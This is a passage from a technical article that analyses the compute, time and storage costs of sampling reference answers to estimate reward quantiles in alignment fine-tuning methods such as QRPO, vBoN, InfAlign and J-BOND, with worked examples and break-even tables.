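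In return, a moving reference distinguishes more precisely among good answers. By the time the policy reaches best-of-64, two samples from a reference that stays one best-of-2 step behind are as informative as 43 samples from a fixed reference, if we compare sampling error with the spread of true quantiles as before. The trainer needs this precision for individual rewards but not for monitoring, so the two tasks can use different references.

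For monitoring, comparing the trained policy with one stored answer from the original model on each of 1,000 prompts would measure a 90 per cent win rate with a standard error of about one percentage point. That is precise enough to detect a policy that has stalled early, but the comparison becomes less useful later because best-of-100 and best-of-1,000 have win rates as close as 99.0 and 99.9 per cent. It also relies on the reward model used in training, whose errors matter more as the policy concentrates on that model's highest scores. Deciding when to stop a run with a moving reference therefore requires a different judge, and it is also useful to record the KL divergence from the original model.

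## What the estimation costs in compute

A trainer who keeps the reference policy fixed can draw its samples once, before training starts, and use them for the whole run. The cost is

cost = P · K · (g + s)

where P is the number of prompts, g is the cost of generating one answer and s is the cost of scoring it.

### A worked example

QRPO's chat training on Magpie-Air used about 98,000 prompts and a model with 8 billion parameters. Suppose an average answer has 500 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) and the reward model is as large as the policy. Generating an answer and scoring it then each take about as much arithmetic as one forward pass. Training on an answer takes about three times as much, because it adds a backward pass, which computes the gradients and takes about twice as much arithmetic as a forward pass.

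The table compares the reference samples with one training pass over two answers per prompt, as in the QRPO runs. The last column assumes that one GPU generates 5,000 tokens per second across many parallel answers, a round number for illustration.

| K | Reference answers | Arithmetic, relative to one training pass | GPU-hours of generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 294,000 | 1 | 8 |
| 20 | 1.96 million | 7 | 54 |
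| 100 | 9.8 million | 33 | 272 |

Reference sampling doubles the compute of a one-pass run at K = 3 and accounts for nearly all of the total at K = 100. The number of prompts matters just as much as K. QRPO's LeetCode run needed 52,000 reference answers at K = 20, about half as many as Magpie-Air needs at K = 1.

The method needs little storage because the trainer only has to keep K scores per prompt and can delete the answers. At K = 100, the 9.8 million scores take up about 39 megabytes, while the answers would take up roughly 20 gigabytes. If the scores are sorted, looking up a new answer's quantile among 100 of them takes about seven comparisons. Amini and colleagues found that vBoN's training loop took as long as ordinary PPO's once they had precomputed the quantile function.

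### InfAlign's figure of 29 per cent

Balashankar and colleagues estimate that sampling for the quantiles takes about 29 per cent of total training time, with K = 100 and training equivalent to 80 epochs. They give these inputs and a 2:1 cost ratio between backward and forward passes, but not the calculation itself. The following reconstruction gives their result. Count one unit for each reference answer and three for each training pass over an answer. Each prompt then needs 100 units for its reference samples and 80 × 3 = 240 units for training:

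100 / (100 + 240) = 29%

Estimation's share of the compute is low because the training run is long. With E epochs the share is K/(K + 3E), so training for only two epochs would raise it to 94 per cent. Estimation and training use equal compute at about 33 epochs.

This count leaves out scoring the reference answers. It also leaves out the new answer that PPO generates and scores each time it visits a prompt, and the reference-policy run on that answer that PPO usually needs to compute the KL penalty. In InfAlign the policy and the reward model are both PaLM-2 S models, so each of these steps takes about one unit of compute. Including them doubles the totals to 200 units for the reference samples and 480 for training, so the reference samples still take 29 per cent of the compute. PPO usually also trains a second model to predict rewards. If that model is the same size, the share falls to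 22 per cent.

### Why generation takes longer than the arithmetic suggests

These figures measure arithmetic, while Balashankar and colleagues present theirs as a share of training time, and the two can differ a great deal. *Jet-RL* (2026) divides the work in reinforcement learning into decoding (generating an answer), prefill (processing existing text), and training. Prefill and training can handle all the tokens of an answer at once, but decoding has to produce them one at a time because each token depends on the ones before it.

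For every new token, the GPU reads the model's weights and the KV cache, which holds intermediate results for earlier tokens, from memory. *SortedRL* (2026) identifies this memory traffic as the main limit on generation speed. An 8-billion-parameter model in a 16-bit format occupies 16 gigabytes, which an H100 GPU needs about 5 milliseconds to read. The arithmetic for one token takes less than 0.02 milliseconds. Answers generated together can share each read of the weights, but each needs its own KV cache, so the GPU's memory limits how many can be generated at once.

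Scoring an answer requires only prefill, so it takes far less time than its share of the arithmetic suggests. *Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* (2025) treats a reward model's scoring time as a negligible part of a training step for this reason. A grader that generates reasoning before its grade is an exception because it also has to decode.

In two recent papers, generating answers took about half or more of the time in reinforcement-learning runs. Gholipour (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, timed the first 60 steps of GRPO training with a 32-billion-parameter model. Generation took 49 per cent of the time when answer lengths matched those in a production service, and 58 per cent when the answers were lengthened to imitate long reasoning. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) reports at least 50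 per cent for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, with generation time roughly proportional to the number of answers.

Answer length greatly affects the share of time spent on generation. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) describes a short first stage of reinforcement learning and a second stage with long reasoning. For an 8-billion-parameter model, generation took 37 per cent of the time in the first stage and 81 per cent in the second. For a 30-billion-parameter model that uses only part of its weights for each token, the share rose from 23 to 87 per cent.

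Other estimates for long answers are similar. *SortedRL* gives 70 per cent for answers of up to 16,000 tokens, and *BatchGen* (2026) gives 60 to 80 per cent. *APRIL* (2025) cites an earlier paper for a typical share above 90 per cent.

*Olmo 3* (2025) reports that its open 32-billion-parameter reasoning model used 20 nodes for generation and 8 separate nodes for training, and that the training nodes spent 75 per cent of their time waiting for data. The report puts the compute for generation at about 5 times that for training, and at 14 times for the 7-billion-parameter model, which used 7 nodes for generation and 2 for training. The ratio of 14 excludes the time when the training nodes were idle. Calculated the same way, the larger model's ratio is 10, so the two published ratios are not comparable. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of the energy used to develop these models,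 finds that generation also used most of the energy in this stage.

A measured share can be used to convert InfAlign's figure into time. Let t be the fraction of a training step spent on generation, in a run that generates each answer once and trains on it once. If a reference answer takes as long to generate as one of the policy's own, reference sampling takes up

K·t / (K·t + E)

of the whole run. With K = 100 and 80 epochs, this is 38 per cent at t = 0.5 and 50 per cent at t = 0.8. InfAlign's tasks were dialogue and summarisation, where answers are fairly short, so the lower figure is probably closer. Even that may be too high, because answers are cheaper to generate before training than during it.

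### What lowers the bill

Drawing reference samples needs no gradients, so it takes much less memory than training. Training an 8-billion-parameter model with a standard optimiser takes about 128 gigabytes for weights, gradients and optimiser state, while generation needs only the 16 gigabytes of weights plus the KV caches. The memory saved can be used to generate more answers at once. Amini and colleagues used vLLM, a library for efficient generation, and preparation for their run with 32 samples per prompt took only ten minutes.

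The reference samples also don't depend on each other, so any number of machines can produce them in any order. During training, a synchronous system must finish the whole batch before updating the policy, so a few very long answers hold up everything else. In the runs that *BatchGen* examines, the last few answers took 30 to 80 per cent of generation time, while the GPUs handled at most half an answer each on average. A trainer who samples in advance can start on the next prompt as soon as any answer finishes, so this idle time occurs only once, at the end of sampling.

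Training systems also have to copy the updated weights to the generation software after each step. *CantoneseLLM v2* reports that preparing for generation, which includes this copying, took 15 per cent of the time in the first stage for the smaller model. If the reference policy is fixed, its weights only have to be copied once.

The largest reduction in compute often comes from reusing the same scores in several runs, as Amini and colleagues recommend. By the count that reproduces InfAlign's 29 per cent, reusing them across a search over nine values of β would reduce the share to 4 per cent. Matrenok and colleagues tried nine combinations of learning rate and β on each of three kinds of training answers, so 27 runs from the same starting model could use one set of reference scores. At K = 100, dividing the reference answers among those runs gives fewer than four per prompt for each run.

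Changing N in vBoN also requires no new samples, because N appears only in the objective. However, the stored estimates become too coarse when N is large, so they can be reused only for smaller values of N.

QRPO can avoid extra sampling by training on the reference answers themselves, as in the LeetCode experiment. The off-policy chat runs drew six answers per prompt, so comparing each answer with the other five would have given K = 5 without further generation. Separate reference samples are still needed when the training answers come from a stronger model, but in those runs one to three were nearly enough.

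### When the reference policy changes

Each time the trainer replaces the reference policy, the stored scores become out of date and the trainer has to sample another P · K reference answers. Matrenok and colleagues note that answers from earlier rounds can still serve as training data.

J-BOND changes its reference a little after every step, at η = 0.02 in its main runs. Cached scores from one step earlier would still be nearly right, but prompts don't return that quickly. With the 128 prompts per step that Sessa and colleagues used and a dataset the size of Magpie-Air, a prompt comes back after about 770 steps, when the old weights contribute almost nothing to the reference. On a dataset of 5,000 prompts, it would come back after 39 steps, when the old weights would still contribute 45 per cent. Caching would then be less inaccurate, but it would always compare against a weaker model than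 intended.

Replacing the reference policy less often makes caching possible within each round, but caching saves compute only if training uses each prompt several times before the next replacement. At 128 prompts per step, a round of 1,000 steps covers the Magpie-Air prompts 1.3 times, so little would be reused.

### One payment or many

J-BOND generates three answers per prompt at each step, one from the policy and two from the reference. vBoN and InfAlign-CTRL also generate an answer from the policy at each visit, so the difference lies in the reference samples alone. If B is the number of prompts per step, J-BOND has generated as many answers after T steps as a method with K stored samples when

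2 · B · T = P · K

or after K/2 passes over the data. Offline QRPO generates no answers during training, so all three of J-BOND's count in that comparison, and the totals match after K/3 passes. For 98,000 prompts and a batch of 128, the break-even points are:

| K | Against vBoN or InfAlign-CTRL | Against offline QRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,150 steps | 770 steps |
| 20 | 7,700 steps | 5,100 steps |
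| 100 | 38,000 steps | 25,500 steps |

For a single pass over a large dataset, J-BOND's two fresh samples therefore take less compute than even three stored ones. InfAlign trains for 80 epochs, past the break-even point of 50, so its 100 stored samples take less compute than two fresh ones at every visit would have. Measured in time, the break-even point comes earlier than the table indicates, because J-BOND generates its answers inside the training loop, which adds waiting and copying. However, J-BOND also uses the better of its two reference answers for imitation, so its samples serve more than the quantile estimate.

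Methods that need many fresh answers at every update use much more compute. *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models* (Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2024) trains a policy for best-of-N use by drawing N answers from the current policy for each prompt. With N = 32, a batch of 32 problems and 2,500 steps, a run generates 2.56 million answers. That is about 213 answers for each of the 12,000 mathematics problems in the training set, more than vBoN's 200 stored samples. J-BOND would generate 240,000 answers on the same schedule.

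Chow and colleagues say this sampling could be prohibitive and that using the answers for only one update is wasteful. They propose using BOND to train a second policy that imitates the best of N, so that one draw from it can replace N draws from the original. The second policy must be updated as the first changes, and training it also requires sampling, so this may not reduce total compute.

The comparison between InfAlign-CTRL and GRPO described earlier shows that stored samples can reduce training compute as well as generation compute. Per prompt, InfAlign-CTRL used about 180 answers, 80 of them from the policy in training, and GRPO used 200. GRPO normally trains on every answer it generates, while InfAlign-CTRL trains only on the 80. If generating an answer takes one unit of compute and training on it takes three, InfAlign-CTRL uses about 420 units per prompt and GRPO uses 800. Most of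 the difference is in training, because reference answers don't need gradient computations.
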